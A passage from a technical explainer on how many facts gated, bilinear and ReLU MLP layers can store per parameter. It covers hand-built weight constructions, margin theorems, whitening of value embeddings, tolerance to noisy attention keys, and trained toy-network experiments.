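Suppose that the layer has a single output and has to return a given real number for each of F keys. Its output for a key k is

Σᵢ σ(gᵢ·k)(aᵢ·k),

where gᵢ and aᵢ are the rows of G and A that belong to hidden unit i. (The output weights can all be 1, because scaling aᵢ has the same effect.) With G fixed, every σ(gᵢ·k) is a known number, so each key gives one linear equation in the entries of A. Each hidden unit supplies d unknowns. With F equations and md unknowns, the layer can't match every list of targets unless md is at least F.

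Dugan and colleagues proved that md ≥ F is also sufficient, except for a set of keys and gate weights that has measure zero. Their proof requires that σ is not a polynomial and that it is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, meets both conditions, and models such as Llama and Qwen use it in their gates. A and G have md entries each, so the layer needs about two parameters per stored number, twice the minimum for real-valued targets.

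For 50,000 keys in 1,000 dimensions, that comes to 50 hidden units and 100,000 parameters. The theorem of Madden and Thrampoulidis for ungated layers requires 100 units, but each has one set of input weights instead of two, so the parameter count is the same.

### An example with six keys

For some keys we can write the solution down by hand. Let the keys be all the differences eᵢ − eⱼ between two coordinate vectors. In three dimensions there are six of them. Let G be the identity matrix and σ the ReLU, so the gate values for eᵢ − eⱼ are 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. (ReLU isn't analytic, but the solution still works for these keys.) If the target for eᵢ − eⱼ is t, Dugan and colleagues put −t in row i and column j of A, and zeros on the diagonal.

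With the targets 5, 2, 7, 1, 4 and 3, the rows of A are (0, −5, −2), (−7, 0, −1) and (−4, −3, 0):

| Key x | Gate ReLU(x) | Ax | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (5, −7, −1) | 5 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, −6, −4) | 2 |
| (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (−5, 7, 1) | 7 |
| (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | (−3, 1, −3) | 1 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 6, 4) | 4 |
| (0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (3, −1, 3) | 3 |

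The matrix A works as a lookup table here, with the gate selecting the row and the −1 in the key selecting the column. At d = 1,000, the same construction stores 999,000 numbers with 1,000 hidden units and about 2 million parameters.

The keys come in opposite pairs, such as the first and third rows of the table. A linear layer that returns 5 for the first key must return −5 for the third, and a bilinear layer must return 5 again. With its ReLU gate, the gated layer can return 7 for the third key.

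### The rank condition

Having enough unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, because the gates also have to respond differently to different keys. Call the m gate values for a key its gate pattern. Suppose that the patterns of some group of keys are all combinations of q basic patterns. The outputs for that group then depend on only qd combinations of the unknowns, so the layer can fit arbitrary targets for at most qd keys in the group. Three ReLU gates with random weights show how this can go wrong. An eighth of all isotropic keys switch off all three gates, and the layer returns 0 for those keys whatever A is. (With 50 gates, this practically never happens.)

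Dugan and colleagues showed that nothing else can go wrong for typical keys. If we treat the gate patterns as given, then for almost all keys the system has a solution for every list of targets exactly when

d × rank(patterns of the keys in S) ≥ |S| for every group S of keys,

where the rank is the number of linearly independent patterns and |S| is the number of keys in the group.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, it is enough to find one set of keys that works, because a determinant that is nonzero for one set of keys is nonzero for almost all of them. The proof uses keys that each point along a single coordinate axis. The equation for such a key involves only one column of A, so the system splits into d separate systems, one per axis. Each of these has a solution if the patterns of its keys are linearly independent. A theorem about matroids, which generalize linear independence,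 shows that the keys can be divided among the axes this way whenever the rank condition holds. A longer version of the argument covers real layers, where the patterns depend on the keys.

A bilinear layer fails the condition when F is large enough. Without σ, the gate pattern of k is Gk, so at most d patterns are linearly independent, however many hidden units there are. The condition therefore limits F to d². The true limit is d(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients in a quadratic form, which is about half of d². At d = 128 this limit is 8,256 keys, and Dugan and colleagues tested their construction on about twice as many.

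Well below that limit, omitting the nonlinearity reduces capacity very little. In a bilinear layer, the product (gᵢ·x)(gⱼ·x) can come from unit i or from unit j, so one unknown is redundant for every pair of units. As long as m is at most d, this leaves md − m(m − 1)/2 useful unknowns. For 50,000 keys at d = 1,000, a bilinear layer therefore needs 52 hidden units, compared with 50 for a layer with a Swish gate.

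### Compressing the values

Building a separate one-number layer for each of the d output coordinates would take 2dF parameters in the input matrices, which is no better than using one hidden unit per fact.

Top-1 retrieval doesn't need exact value vectors, however, so Dugan and colleagues store a short code for each value and let the output matrix expand it:

1. For each value vector vⱼ, choose a target output uⱼ that scores higher against vⱼ than against any other value.
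2. Draw a random d × r matrix D, with r smaller than d, and give each value the code Dᵀuⱼ, which is a list of r numbers.
3. Build r one-number layers side by side, so that together they turn each key into the code of its value.
4. Multiply the code by D to get an output of length d.

The output is DDᵀuⱼ, a noisy copy of uⱼ. The correct value vⱼ scores higher than another value vₗ if the inner product of Dᵀ(vⱼ − vₗ) with Dᵀuⱼ is positive. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, such inner products stay close to what they were before the projection if r is large enough. The required r grows with the logarithm of the number of inner products, which is about M² here, so r only has to grow like log M.

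The proved bound is too loose to be useful at moderate sizes. For 50,000 isotropic values and a 99% chance of success, it requires codes of about 1,800 numbers, which are longer than the 1,000-dimensional vectors they replace. A rough calculation suggests that much shorter codes could work. If each isotropic value is its own target output, a given wrong value scores higher than the correct one with a probability of at most about 2^(−r/2), ignoring the small overlaps between the values themselves. The expected number of errors among M² pairs then drops to one at r = 4 log₂ M, which is about 62 for 50,000 values.

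With 62 code numbers and 50 hidden units for each, the layer has 3,100 hidden units and 9.3 million parameters, or 186 per fact. That is about a sixth of the earlier estimate for random ReLU features, but more than eight times what a single matrix with slightly longer embeddings would need. G and D are random, and only A, with 3.1 million entries, depends on which key goes with which value.

Unlike the random-feature memory, this layer handles repeated values without difficulty, because the one-number layers can fit any list of targets. The layer is also smaller when there are fewer distinct values. With two sports, a one-number code is enough, so 50 hidden units can store the sports of 50,000 athletes.

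The construction uses on the order of F log M/ρ² parameters in total, where ρ measures how easy the values are to separate. For isotropic values ρ is about 0.7, so the parameter count grows at the same rate as the counting bound. But that bound assumes a constant number of bits per parameter. Dugan and colleagues argue that their construction needs bits per parameter proportional to log F, which would put the total number of bits a factor of log F above the minimum. This isn't fully proved, because their argument assumes that each one-number layer has far more equations than unknowns, whereas an exact fit requires at least as many unknowns as equations. The claim is still plausible, since random systems with equally many equations and unknowns rarely have enormous solutions.

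### Decodability

Dugan and colleagues call ρ the decodability of the values and define it as

ρ = max over u₁, …, u_M of min over j ≠ l of ⟨vⱼ − vₗ, uⱼ⟩ / (|uⱼ| |vⱼ − vₗ|).

Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between an output uⱼ and the direction that separates vⱼ from a competitor. So ρ is the smallest of these cosines when we choose the outputs to make that minimum as large as possible.

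In the earlier example with values e₁ and 2e₁, the best outputs are −e₁ and e₁. Both cosines are 1, so ρ is as high as it can be even though the two value vectors point in the same direction. Adding a third value, 3e₁, lowers ρ to 0, because an output that retrieves 2e₁ would need a positive inner product with both e₁ and −e₁, which is impossible. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues point out in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* that no MLP can store every fact set when ρ is zero or negative.

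Moving the middle value slightly off the line makes all three values retrievable, but the factor 1/ρ² is large. For (1, 0), (2, 0.1) and (3, 0), the best output for the middle value is (0, 1) and ρ is about 0.1, so 1/ρ² is about 100, compared with 2 for isotropic values.

Whitening the values avoids much of this overhead. It subtracts their mean and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. This turns the three points above into an equilateral triangle, for which ρ is 0.87 and 1/ρ² is 1.33, about 76 times smaller than before. If T is the whitening matrix and a layer retrieves the whitened values with an output o, then Tᵀo retrieves the original ones, because ⟨Tv, o⟩ = ⟨v, Tᵀo⟩. We can therefore multiply Tᵀ into the output matrix once, so the layer needs no extra parameters.

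Whitening is a rule of thumb and doesn't always find the transformation with the highest ρ. A linear map that stretches some directions κ times as much as others can raise or lower ρ by at most a factor of κ.

### How large the layers were in practice

Dugan and colleagues drew vectors uniformly from the unit sphere and used the same vectors as keys and values, as in language models that share their input and output embeddings. They then searched for the smallest layer of each kind that retrieved every fact in a random one-to-one fact set.

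Dugan and colleagues report that their construction needed between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the random-feature construction. At d = 128, the factor was about 4 for small fact sets and grew with the number of facts, until the random-feature construction stopped working at around 16,000 facts. The parameter count of the solved layers kept growing at the same rate as that of trained layers.

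Trained gated layers were still about 20 times smaller. To find out where the difference comes from, Dugan and colleagues replaced parts of the construction with trained versions. Training the hidden layer to produce the given codes raised capacity about threefold. Training the codes and the output matrix instead raised it about fourfold, so random projection is a wasteful way to compress the values. Training both halves, one after the other, raised capacity about eightfold and left a gap of about 4 to layers trained as a whole. (These are rounded figures and don't multiply out exactly.)

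The remaining gap probably comes from the design, which gives each code number its own block of hidden units and requires the hidden layer to reproduce every code closely. A layer trained as a whole can share units between code numbers, and its output only has to rank the right value highest. In July 2026, Garcia and colleagues reported a bilinear construction, also without gradient descent, that needs only about 6–10 times as many parameters as trained bilinear layers.

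To test ρ, Dugan and colleagues stretched the value vectors by different amounts. For a fixed number of facts, ρ predicted the size of both the solved and the trained layers with an R² above 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Coherence, a more common measure that takes the largest overlap between any two vectors, had an R² of only 0.44 for solved layers and 0.10 for trained ones. Coherence can mislead because adding the same long vector to every value raises it to nearly 1 without changing the differences between values that retrieval depends on.

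Dugan and colleagues conclude from the high R² on both kinds of layer that ρ is a property of near-optimal fact-storing MLPs in general. This is hard to reconcile with their result on whitening. Since the output matrix can absorb any invertible transformation of the values, the smallest layer that can store the facts has the same size before and after whitening, while ρ can change a great deal. A layer's capacity with the best available weights therefore depends on whether ρ is positive, but not on how large it is. The correlation for trained layers more likely arises because gradient descent works less well on stretched values. Consistent with this, whitening the values before training also made the trained layers smaller.

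Whitening reduced the number of parameters in the solved layers by a factor of up to 32. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters had made the difficult embeddings by stretching isotropic ones, and whitening undid the stretching exactly. Real embeddings may be crowded in ways that no linear map can undo. Whitened layers are also harder to use inside a transformer.

### Whether the gate stores more

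The construction depends on the gate at only one point, where fixing G makes the output linear in A. Dugan and colleagues show that an ungated layer can imitate this with pairs of nearly identical hidden units, like those of Bubeck and colleagues. For a small number ε,

[σ(g·x + ε a·x) − σ(g·x − ε a·x)] / 2ε ≈ σ′(g·x)(a·x),

and the right-hand side is a gated unit whose gate is the slope σ′. The error can be as small as we like, and for ReLU it vanishes on the stored keys. The resulting ReLU network needs up to four times fewer parameters than the one Bubeck and colleagues built.

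A gated unit and an ungated pair both have 2d input weights. In a full layer, the gated unit also has d output weights and the pair has 2d, so the totals are 3d and 4d. In the running example, the ungated layer would have 12.4 million parameters, compared with 9.3 million for the gated layer. This difference is mostly due to how the parameters are counted, since the second set of output weights in each pair is the negative of the first.

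In the six-key example, the ungated layer is smaller because it uses one 3 × 3 matrix, while the gated layer uses two. Dugan and colleagues use the output Σ ReLU(Ax − 1), with ones on the diagonal of A and targets between 0 and 1. If we divide the earlier targets by ten, the rows of A are (1, −0.5, −0.2), (−0.7, 1, −0.1) and (−0.4, −0.3, 1). For the key (1, −1, 0), the three hidden units receive 0.5, −2.7 and −1.1, so ReLU leaves only the target, 0.5. The other five keys work the same way.

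Trained layers show no clear advantage for gates either. Dugan and colleagues trained Swish-gated and ReLU MLPs on between 256 and 16,384 facts and placed them inside small transformers. The smallest gated MLPs that the transformers could use had almost the same number of parameters as the smallest ReLU ones. This test measured usability as well as storage, so it could have missed a small difference in capacity.

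Gates make the weights easier to find and the theorems easier to prove, but none of this is evidence that they store more facts per parameter. A gated layer does have one practical advantage over the ungated imitation, because it can avoid the very large output weights that the pairs require.

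## A bilinear layer as an outer-product memory, and the margin that noisy keys require

Dugan and colleagues solve a large system of equations to find the weights of their gated layer. A bilinear layer can be built without solving such a system. Garcia and colleagues fill both of its input matrices with random numbers and compute the output matrix with the outer-product rule. This layer stores fewer facts than a trained one, but its margins are easy to calculate. The margins matter inside a transformer because the MLP receives only a noisy version of each stored key.

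### Products as longer keys

The construction has three steps:

1. Draw every entry of A and G independently from a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. For each key k, compute the m features φ(k) = (Ak ⊙ Gk)/√m.
3. Add up one outer product per fact, B = Σ v φ(k)ᵀ.

For a query z, the layer returns Σ v′⟨φ(k′), φ(z)⟩, summed over all stored facts. This is the output of an ordinary outer-product memory, except that the similarity of two keys is now the inner product of their features. (Garcia and colleagues call it a Hebbian memory, which is another name for the same thing.)

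A hidden unit with weight vectors a and g contributes the product of (a·k′)(a·z) and (g·k′)(g·z) to this similarity. The first factor averages to ⟨k′, z⟩ over random a, and the second averages to the same value over random g. Because a and g are independent, the product averages to ⟨k′, z⟩². The ReLU memory built from random features can approximate the same square, but with much more noise at a given width.

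A squared overlap is an inner product between longer vectors. In the earlier example, the key for France is (1, 0) and the key for Japan is (0.6, 0.8). Replacing each key with the products of all pairs of its coordinates gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.36, 0.48, 0.48, 0.64), whose inner product is 0.36, the square of 0.6. The list of products has d² entries, and each hidden unit computes one random combination of them. The layer is therefore a linear memory whose keys have m entries instead of d.

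### The margin theorem

As in the ReLU memory, a stored key's similarity to itself is close to 1, while the similarity between two unrelated isotropic keys is their squared overlap, about 1/d, plus a random error of about 1/√m. With d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the squared overlap is about 0.001 and the random error is about 0.01, so the random error matters more.

Each of the other facts contributes its similarity times ⟨v′, v − u⟩, where v is the right value and u a competitor. This inner product has a typical size of √(2/d). Over F facts with random signs, the contributions add up to cross-talk with a standard deviation of about √(2F/(md)). As with the outer-product matrix, the worst of about F² comparisons is about 2√(log F) standard deviations from the average. The smallest margin is therefore roughly

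1 − √(8F log F/(md)).

Garcia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the smallest margin is at least 1 − C√(F log F/(md)). They don't specify the constant C, but the rough calculation suggests it is about 2.8. The margin is positive once md exceeds C²F log F, so the layer needs on the order of F log F parameters. In their experiments with isotropic embeddings, the measured margins varied with F and m as predicted, with an R² of at least 0.97.

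The condition md > 8F log F is the one for the outer-product matrix, d² > 8F log F, adjusted for the longer keys. For 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, it requires about 4,400 hidden units, or 13.2 million parameters. That is a quarter of the estimate for random ReLU features and somewhat more than the 9.3 million for the solved gated layer.

The best single matrix, with slightly longer embeddings, needs a twelfth as many parameters as the bilinear layer. A factor of three comes from A and G, which make up two-thirds of the layer and contain no information about the facts. The remaining factor of four comes from the outer-product rule, whose constant is 8, compared with 2 for the best matrix.

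Choosing A and G more cleverly would not help much as long as the output matrix follows this rule. The F × F table of similarities between stored keys has diagonal entries of about 1, so its eigenvalues add up to about F. With m features, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least F²/m. A key's squared similarities to the other keys must therefore add up to at least F/m − 1 on average. In the running example this minimum is 10.4, while random features give about 11.5.

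Garcia and colleagues use this argument to show that their margin is optimal, up to constants and logarithmic factors, among memories with m features and near-equal self-similarities. The argument applies only if the features don't depend on the values and the memory adds up plain value vectors. A trained layer doesn't have to meet either condition.

### Where extra width stops helping

The random error shrinks as the layer gets wider, but the squared overlaps between keys remain. If we include both, the standard deviation of the cross-talk is about

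√((2F/d)(1/m + 3/d²)).

The two terms in the second bracket are equal at m = d²/3, which is about 333,000 hidden units at d = 1,000. Far beyond that width, the cross-talk is the same as for the exact square, which is of order √(F log F/d³) for the worst comparison. The table shows the resulting number of facts at d = 1,000.

| Hidden units | Facts stored (estimate) | Parameters per fact |
|---|---|---|
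| 1,000 | 13,100 | 230 |
| 10,000 | 105,000 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 713,000 | 420 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 million | 1,400 |
| No limit | 2.8 million | – |

The parameter count therefore grows as F log F only while F log F is small compared with d³. This limit is consistent with the ceiling that every bilinear layer reaches at a width of order d².

The formal theorem covers an even narrower range. It requires the width m to be at least L³ and at most d²/L, where L is a constant plus the logarithm of F² divided by the allowed probability of failure. For 50,000 facts and a 1% chance of failure, L is at least 26. At d = 1,000, m must then lie between about 18,000 and 38,000, and when d is below about 690, no width qualifies. Most of the experiments use a d of at most 128. Their margins still follow the formula, so the lower limit on m is probably a limitation of the proof rather than of the layer.

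The theorem also assumes that every fact has its own random value. Repeated values add as much cross-talk here as in the ReLU memory, so the plain recipe is poorly suited to questions with few possible answers.

### What "optimal" counts

Garcia and colleagues call the capacity information-theoretically optimal because order F log F parameters match the counting bound. But the theorem allows real numbers of unlimited precision, so the number of parameters matches the bound but the number of bits may not.

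The bit count starts from a layer whose smallest margin is a positive constant. Its weights, and the sensitivity of its outputs to those weights, grow at most polynomially in d, so rounding each weight to a number of bits proportional to log d preserves at least half the margin. The total is on the order of F log F log d bits, a factor of log d above the minimum.

If we instead fix the precision at log d bits per weight, the counting bound requires about F log F/log d parameters, which is of order F if the number of facts F is a fixed power of d. The construction is therefore optimal up to a logarithm, much closer than the guarantee from Nichani and colleagues, which has eleven extra logarithms. The proof for the newer construction allows for the worst case, in which all the rounding errors add up, so fewer bits may be enough in practice.

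### Every MLP has this form

The paper's title, *MLPs are Hebbians*, refers to a more general theorem. Take any MLP of the form Bφ(x), with any weights, and feed it a list of inputs x₁, …, x_F. Let yᵢ be its output for xᵢ, and let S be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the list. If S is invertible, the MLP's output for every possible input z is

(1/F) Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z), where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀS⁻¹φ(z).

This is an outer-product memory with the yᵢ as stored values. Multiplying by S⁻¹ whitens the features, much like the whitening of value vectors but without subtracting the mean.

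The proof uses yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ). The average of the F outer products yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is therefore BS, and multiplying by S⁻¹ on the right gives B. With a single hidden unit, one example is enough. If its feature equals 2, the stored output is 2b and the similarity to z is φ(z)/2. Their product is bφ(z), the unit's output on z.

The theorem is useful for splitting the margin of any MLP into signal and cross-talk. It is less informative about how trained MLPs store facts. The yᵢ are the layer's own outputs and may look nothing like the value embeddings. The identity also holds for an MLP with random weights that stores no facts, and for any list of inputs with enough independent features, even if none of them is a key. The theorem would be true whether or not gradient descent arrives at something like the outer-product rule.

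Unlike the random recipe, a trained layer can adapt its features and outputs to the facts. Garcia and colleagues test how much of this adaptation a few linear calculations can reproduce.

### Two improved variants

The whitened variant keeps the random A and G but multiplies the output matrix by S⁻¹, with a small correction for numerical stability. This amounts to fitting B by least-squares linear regression to predict the value vectors from the features.

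Whitening helps most when the layer has nearly as many hidden units as facts. It lowers the average sum of squared similarities to F/m − 1, the minimum from the eigenvalue argument, which approaches zero as m approaches F. With 50,000 facts and 4,400 units, the gain is only about 10%. The experiments used far fewer facts, at most 16,384 in 128 dimensions. By the rough estimate above, the plain recipe can't store more than about 9,500 facts at that dimension, however wide the layer is. This may be why Garcia and colleagues describe the whitened variant, not the plain one, as the first formula to show the optimal growth rate in experiments.

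The data-dependent variant also adjusts the input matrices:

1. Start with the random A and G and the plain output matrix B.
2. Keep A and B fixed, and choose G so that the outputs are as close as possible to the value vectors.
3. Keep the new G and the old B fixed, and choose A in the same way.
4. Discard B and compute a new one from the new features by regression.

Each of these problems is linear because the output of a bilinear layer is linear in any one of its three matrices. Garcia and colleagues call the result a closed-form construction, though it could equally be called a fitting procedure that stops after three rounds.

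They compared the variants by searching for the narrowest layer of each that stored every fact in a random one-to-one fact set, with 64, 90 or 128 dimensions. The baseline, a ReLU-gated version of Nichani and colleagues' random-feature memory, needed 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the data-dependent variant. The data-dependent variant needed about 6 to 10 times as many as a bilinear layer trained by gradient descent.

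The baseline used the lowest polynomial degree that the construction allows, so the large ratios don't come from an unnecessarily high degree. Garcia and colleagues consider this degree the fairest choice because it also produces roughly quadratic similarities. The remaining gap to trained layers shows that adjusting each input matrix once, against an output matrix that the procedure then discards, achieves only part of what joint training does.

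### Clustered embeddings

For embeddings that aren't isotropic, Garcia and colleagues derive a margin bound that depends on four measurable quantities: signal strength, key crowding, value crowding, and whether the two kinds of crowding coincide. Key crowding measures how strongly a query activates unrelated facts. Value crowding measures how much the other values overlap with the difference between the right value and its competitor.

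If the keys for Norway and Sweden overlap, a query for Norway's capital also adds some of Stockholm's vector to the output. When many neighbouring countries have overlapping keys, these contributions reinforce one another if the capitals' vectors are similar and largely cancel if they are unrelated. Garcia and colleagues call this relationship the alignment between keys and values.

The required number of parameters grows with the square of each penalty, so doubling any one penalty or halving the signal quadruples the size of the layer. The bound assumes that each value vector scores at least as high against itself as against any other value, which is always true for vectors of equal length.

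In tests with keys, values or both crowded along one direction, the bound tracked the measured margins with an R² of at least 0.95. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers measure the alignment on the finished layer, and multiplying it by the two crowding terms comes close to computing the cross-talk itself. The bound is more useful for explaining why a layer has a small margin than for predicting its capacity from the embeddings alone.

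In practice, moderately crowded keys and values stopped both the random-feature baseline and the plain bilinear recipe from following the F log F rate. On the same keys and values, the data-dependent variant needed only 4 to 8 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

Garcia and colleagues also tried embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They recorded the input and output of the MLP in one of its middle layers for 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and treated each input-output pair as a fact. When they required 98% correct retrieval, the size of the whitened variant grew at the predicted rate as the number of facts rose from 512 to 16,384. This shows that the recipe works with the geometry of real activations, but not how Qwen stores its own facts, since Garcia and colleagues built a new layer.

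### Noisy keys from the attention layer

In a transformer, the MLP gets its input from the attention layer, whose output is a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt. In standard attention, none of these weights is exactly zero, so irrelevant tokens always contribute to the key.

To study this, Dugan and colleagues introduced a recall task in which each prompt consists of junk tokens and a single key token, and the model has to output the key's value. The prompt "The capital of France is" has the same structure, with unimportant words around the part that identifies the fact.

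Garcia and colleagues trained an attention layer to pick out the key, froze it, and connected it to MLPs of different widths, each trained to store 2,048 facts in 128 dimensions. The combined model needed a wider MLP to answer every prompt than the MLP alone needed to retrieve every fact from exact keys. It answered every prompt only when the smallest margin was well above zero. In a separate experiment, longer stretches of junk made the keys noisier.

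A short calculation shows what the MLP needs. Suppose that moving the input by a distance ε moves the output by at most Λε. The smallest such Λ is the layer's Lipschitz constant. A fact with margin γ against a competitor u is then safe as long as

ε < γ/(Λ|v − u|).

Doubling the output matrix doubles both γ and Λ, so only their ratio matters. A layer can tolerate more noise if its margins are larger or its output changes less abruptly.

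For the bilinear construction, a larger margin changes the constant in the required width but not its growth rate. By the rough formula, raising the smallest margin from just above zero to one half requires four times as much width, or about 18,000 hidden units instead of 4,400 in the running example. A matrix close to its maximum capacity can't reach such a margin at fixed dimension, because its best possible margin is near zero.

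Garcia and colleagues prove that a transformer block can store F facts with order F log F MLP parameters if the attention noise is small enough. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a plain-language account of the same work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, puts the noise limit at √(d/(F log F)), leaving out constants. For 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 4% of a key's length. If the noise stays at 10%, the guarantee covers only about 10,800 facts, no matter how wide the MLP is. So the optimal rate holds for large fact sets only if attention becomes more precise as the number of facts grows.

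This limit is probably too strict for noise unrelated to the stored keys, because the proof assumes that noise changes every similarity by the largest possible amount. Noise in a random direction overlaps little with the key. In the running example, 10% noise of this kind would weaken even the worst-affected signal by only about 3% and increase the cross-talk by about 1%. In a test with random noise, the smallest margin fell in proportion to the noise, as the theorem predicts. But the test used only one combination of F, d and m, so it doesn't show how the tolerance depends on the number of facts.

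### Capacity against usability

Dugan and colleagues had already found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use it. The measured Lipschitz constant predicted which MLPs were usable, in line with the calculation above. Whitening the value embeddings reduces the number of parameters needed for storage but raises the Lipschitz constant, because the layer must produce large outputs in directions where the original values barely differ.

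The training objective also affects how well a transformer can use the stored facts. For a task with 16,384 facts, Garcia and colleagues trained an MLP with cross-entropy loss until it retrieved every fact from exact keys, but the transformer containing it reached only about 90% accuracy. When they trained an MLP of the same size to reproduce the value vectors themselves, a stricter requirement than ranking the right value first, the transformer reached 99.8%.

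To measure capacity inside a transformer, they froze an MLP, trained an attention layer around it, and then replaced the MLP with one that stored new facts. The block passed only if it answered correctly without further training, which prevents the attention layer from memorising the answers. They also had to remove the connection that lets attention output bypass the MLP and fix two of the attention matrices, so the block isn't quite standard.

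In this test, the random-feature baseline needed about 15 to 63 times as many parameters as the data-dependent variant, which needed at most 3 times as many as a trained MLP. That last gap is smaller than the factor of 6 to 10 for exact keys, probably because a trained layer of minimal size has almost no margin and must grow before a transformer can use it, while the construction starts with a larger margin. The comparison used only one random seed, with 64 to 8,192 facts in 128 dimensions.

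Under an easier test, which required only 99% accuracy with the original MLP, trained MLPs and all three bilinear constructions appeared to store 2 to 8 times as many facts at the same size as under the stricter test. Garcia and colleagues suspect that the attention layer stored some of the facts. Their transformer experiment with Qwen embeddings used the easier kind of test, so its results may include facts stored outside the MLP.

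Replacing the MLP can also edit facts. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on 16,384 book-author pairs. After they swapped in an MLP with 10% of the authors changed, the model scored 0.999 on a combined measure of changed facts, rephrased prompts and unchanged facts, while the best of three methods that edit existing weights scored 0.550.

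## How trained toy networks compare with hand-built ones

Networks built with any of the weight formulas described so far store fewer facts than networks of the same size trained by gradient descent. The most efficient formula, the data-dependent bilinear recipe of Garcia and colleagues, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer to store the same number of facts. Experimenters usually measure what training achieves by fixing the size of a network, training it on larger and larger fact sets, and finding the largest set it learns. The result depends on the training as well as the network, so it is only a lower bound on capacity.

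### Trained matrices and MLPs

Nichani and colleagues ran this search for matrices and ReLU MLPs, using one-to-one facts and isotropic embeddings with up to about 100 dimensions. They trained each network for 16,384 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. They counted a fact set as stored if accuracy reached 99% at any point during training.

The required d² grew in proportion to F log F for matrices, as did the required md for MLPs with hidden widths m of d, 2d, 4d and 8d. Increasing m beyond d would not have improved two linear layers, so the gains beyond that width come from the ReLU. The logarithm disappeared with only 32 values.

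Nichani and colleagues report these growth rates but not the constants. Constants measured at such small sizes would be hard to interpret anyway, because the leading-order formula predicts about 750 facts for a matrix with d = 100, while the corrected formula predicts about 1,200.

The 99% rule also affects comparisons between training and formulas, because a formula that produces uneven margins looks much better when a few errors are allowed. With 50,000 facts, the earlier rough estimate is that the outer-product matrix needs d² ≈ 87F to retrieve every fact, about 49F to retrieve 99% of them, and about 35F to retrieve 90%. The best matrix needs only about 22F to retrieve every fact, because its scores for the correct answers are nearly equal.

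Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on their factual recall task, using 32-token prompts. They varied the sizes of the attention layer and the MLP in more than twenty combinations. The number of facts the transformers stored grew linearly with the total parameter count, including when there were many more subjects than relations.

### Bits per parameter

Liu measured a constant by counting bits instead of correct answers. The keys were random Gaussian vectors with 10 dimensions, and each had one of 10 values at random. The number of stored bits is

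F × (log 10 − final loss) / log 2,

where the loss is the average cross-entropy. A network that gives every right answer a probability of one half thus gets credit for 2.3 bits per fact, out of a possible 3.3.

By this measure, a linear model stored about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 2.4 for a two-layer MLP. The comparison is reasonably fair to the linear model because, with 10 values in 10 dimensions, 90 of the 100 coefficients in its matrix affect the answers. The gap may not carry over to larger dimensions or one-to-one facts.

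Networks with squared ReLU or SiLU (also called Swish) stored more facts than those with plain ReLU. Higher powers of ReLU should in theory increase storage further, but they made training unstable.

### Facts about pairs of tokens

Boris the Brave (2025), in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, studied a minimal task with summed keys. The network receives a pair of tokens and has to output the random bit assigned to that pair. It adds the two token embeddings and passes the sum through a ReLU MLP.

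We can arrange the bits in a table, with a row for each first token and a column for each second token. Each hidden unit contributes a table too. Suppose the target has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). One unit gives the first and third tokens in each position a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, then subtracts 1 from the total. After the ReLU, it outputs 1 only where both tokens have a weight of 1, which covers the four corners of the table. A second unit covers the top two cells of the middle column in the same way. Adding the two tables gives the target.

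Trained networks were messier than hand-built ones. They used weights of many sizes, subtracted units as well as adding them, and spread the solution over all units. With random embeddings and a hidden width close to d, the loss reached zero when the network had about half as many parameters as the table had cells, which is about 2 bits per parameter. The best hand-built solution stored 1.58 bits per parameter, roughly what a network could store if each weight took one of three values (log₂ 3 bits).

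Experiments from July 2026 extended the task to many labels. The main tests used 16 labels, 16 hidden units, 16-dimensional embeddings and 32 possible tokens in each position, which allows 1,024 pairs. The experimenters trained 11 networks from different starting weights on the same random facts. They counted the fact set as learned if at least one network got every fact right. They repeated the search with different parts of a one-layer transformer switched on or off.

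Adding an MLP had the largest effect, increasing the number of learned facts by 60% to 373%, depending on the network's other parts. Some networks learned all 1,024 pairs, so the true gains may be larger. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth variant, changed the number of learned facts by −0.2% to 13%.

Normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, increased capacity by 79% to 174% in networks without an MLP, but by only 2% to 42% in networks with one. The first result is surprising because, without an output bias, normalization just before the output multiplies all scores by the same positive number, so it can't change the highest-scoring label. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier training.

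Without an MLP or normalization, the best networks learned 208 facts. Their scores are sums of one term for each token, so exclusive-or patterns limit what they can store. A reader who re-ran part of the study found that adding a plain ReLU MLP, without biases or normalization, raised the maximum to 832. Each fact carries 4 bits. If we merge consecutive matrices with no nonlinearity between them, the network without an MLP has 1,024 weights and the one with an MLP has 1,280, which gives the last two rows of this table:

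| Task | Trained network | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated keys, 10 values (Liu) | Linear | 1 |
| Unrelated keys, 10 values (Liu) | Two-layer MLP | 2.4 |
| Token pairs, 2 values (Boris the Brave) | ReLU MLP | 2 |
| Token pairs, 16 values | No MLP | 0.8 |
| Token pairs, 16 values | ReLU MLP | 2.6 |

The three MLP figures are close to one another, considering how much the tasks and success criteria differ. The last figure would be about 1.9 if we counted every weight before merging.

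### A network that identifies labels by silent units

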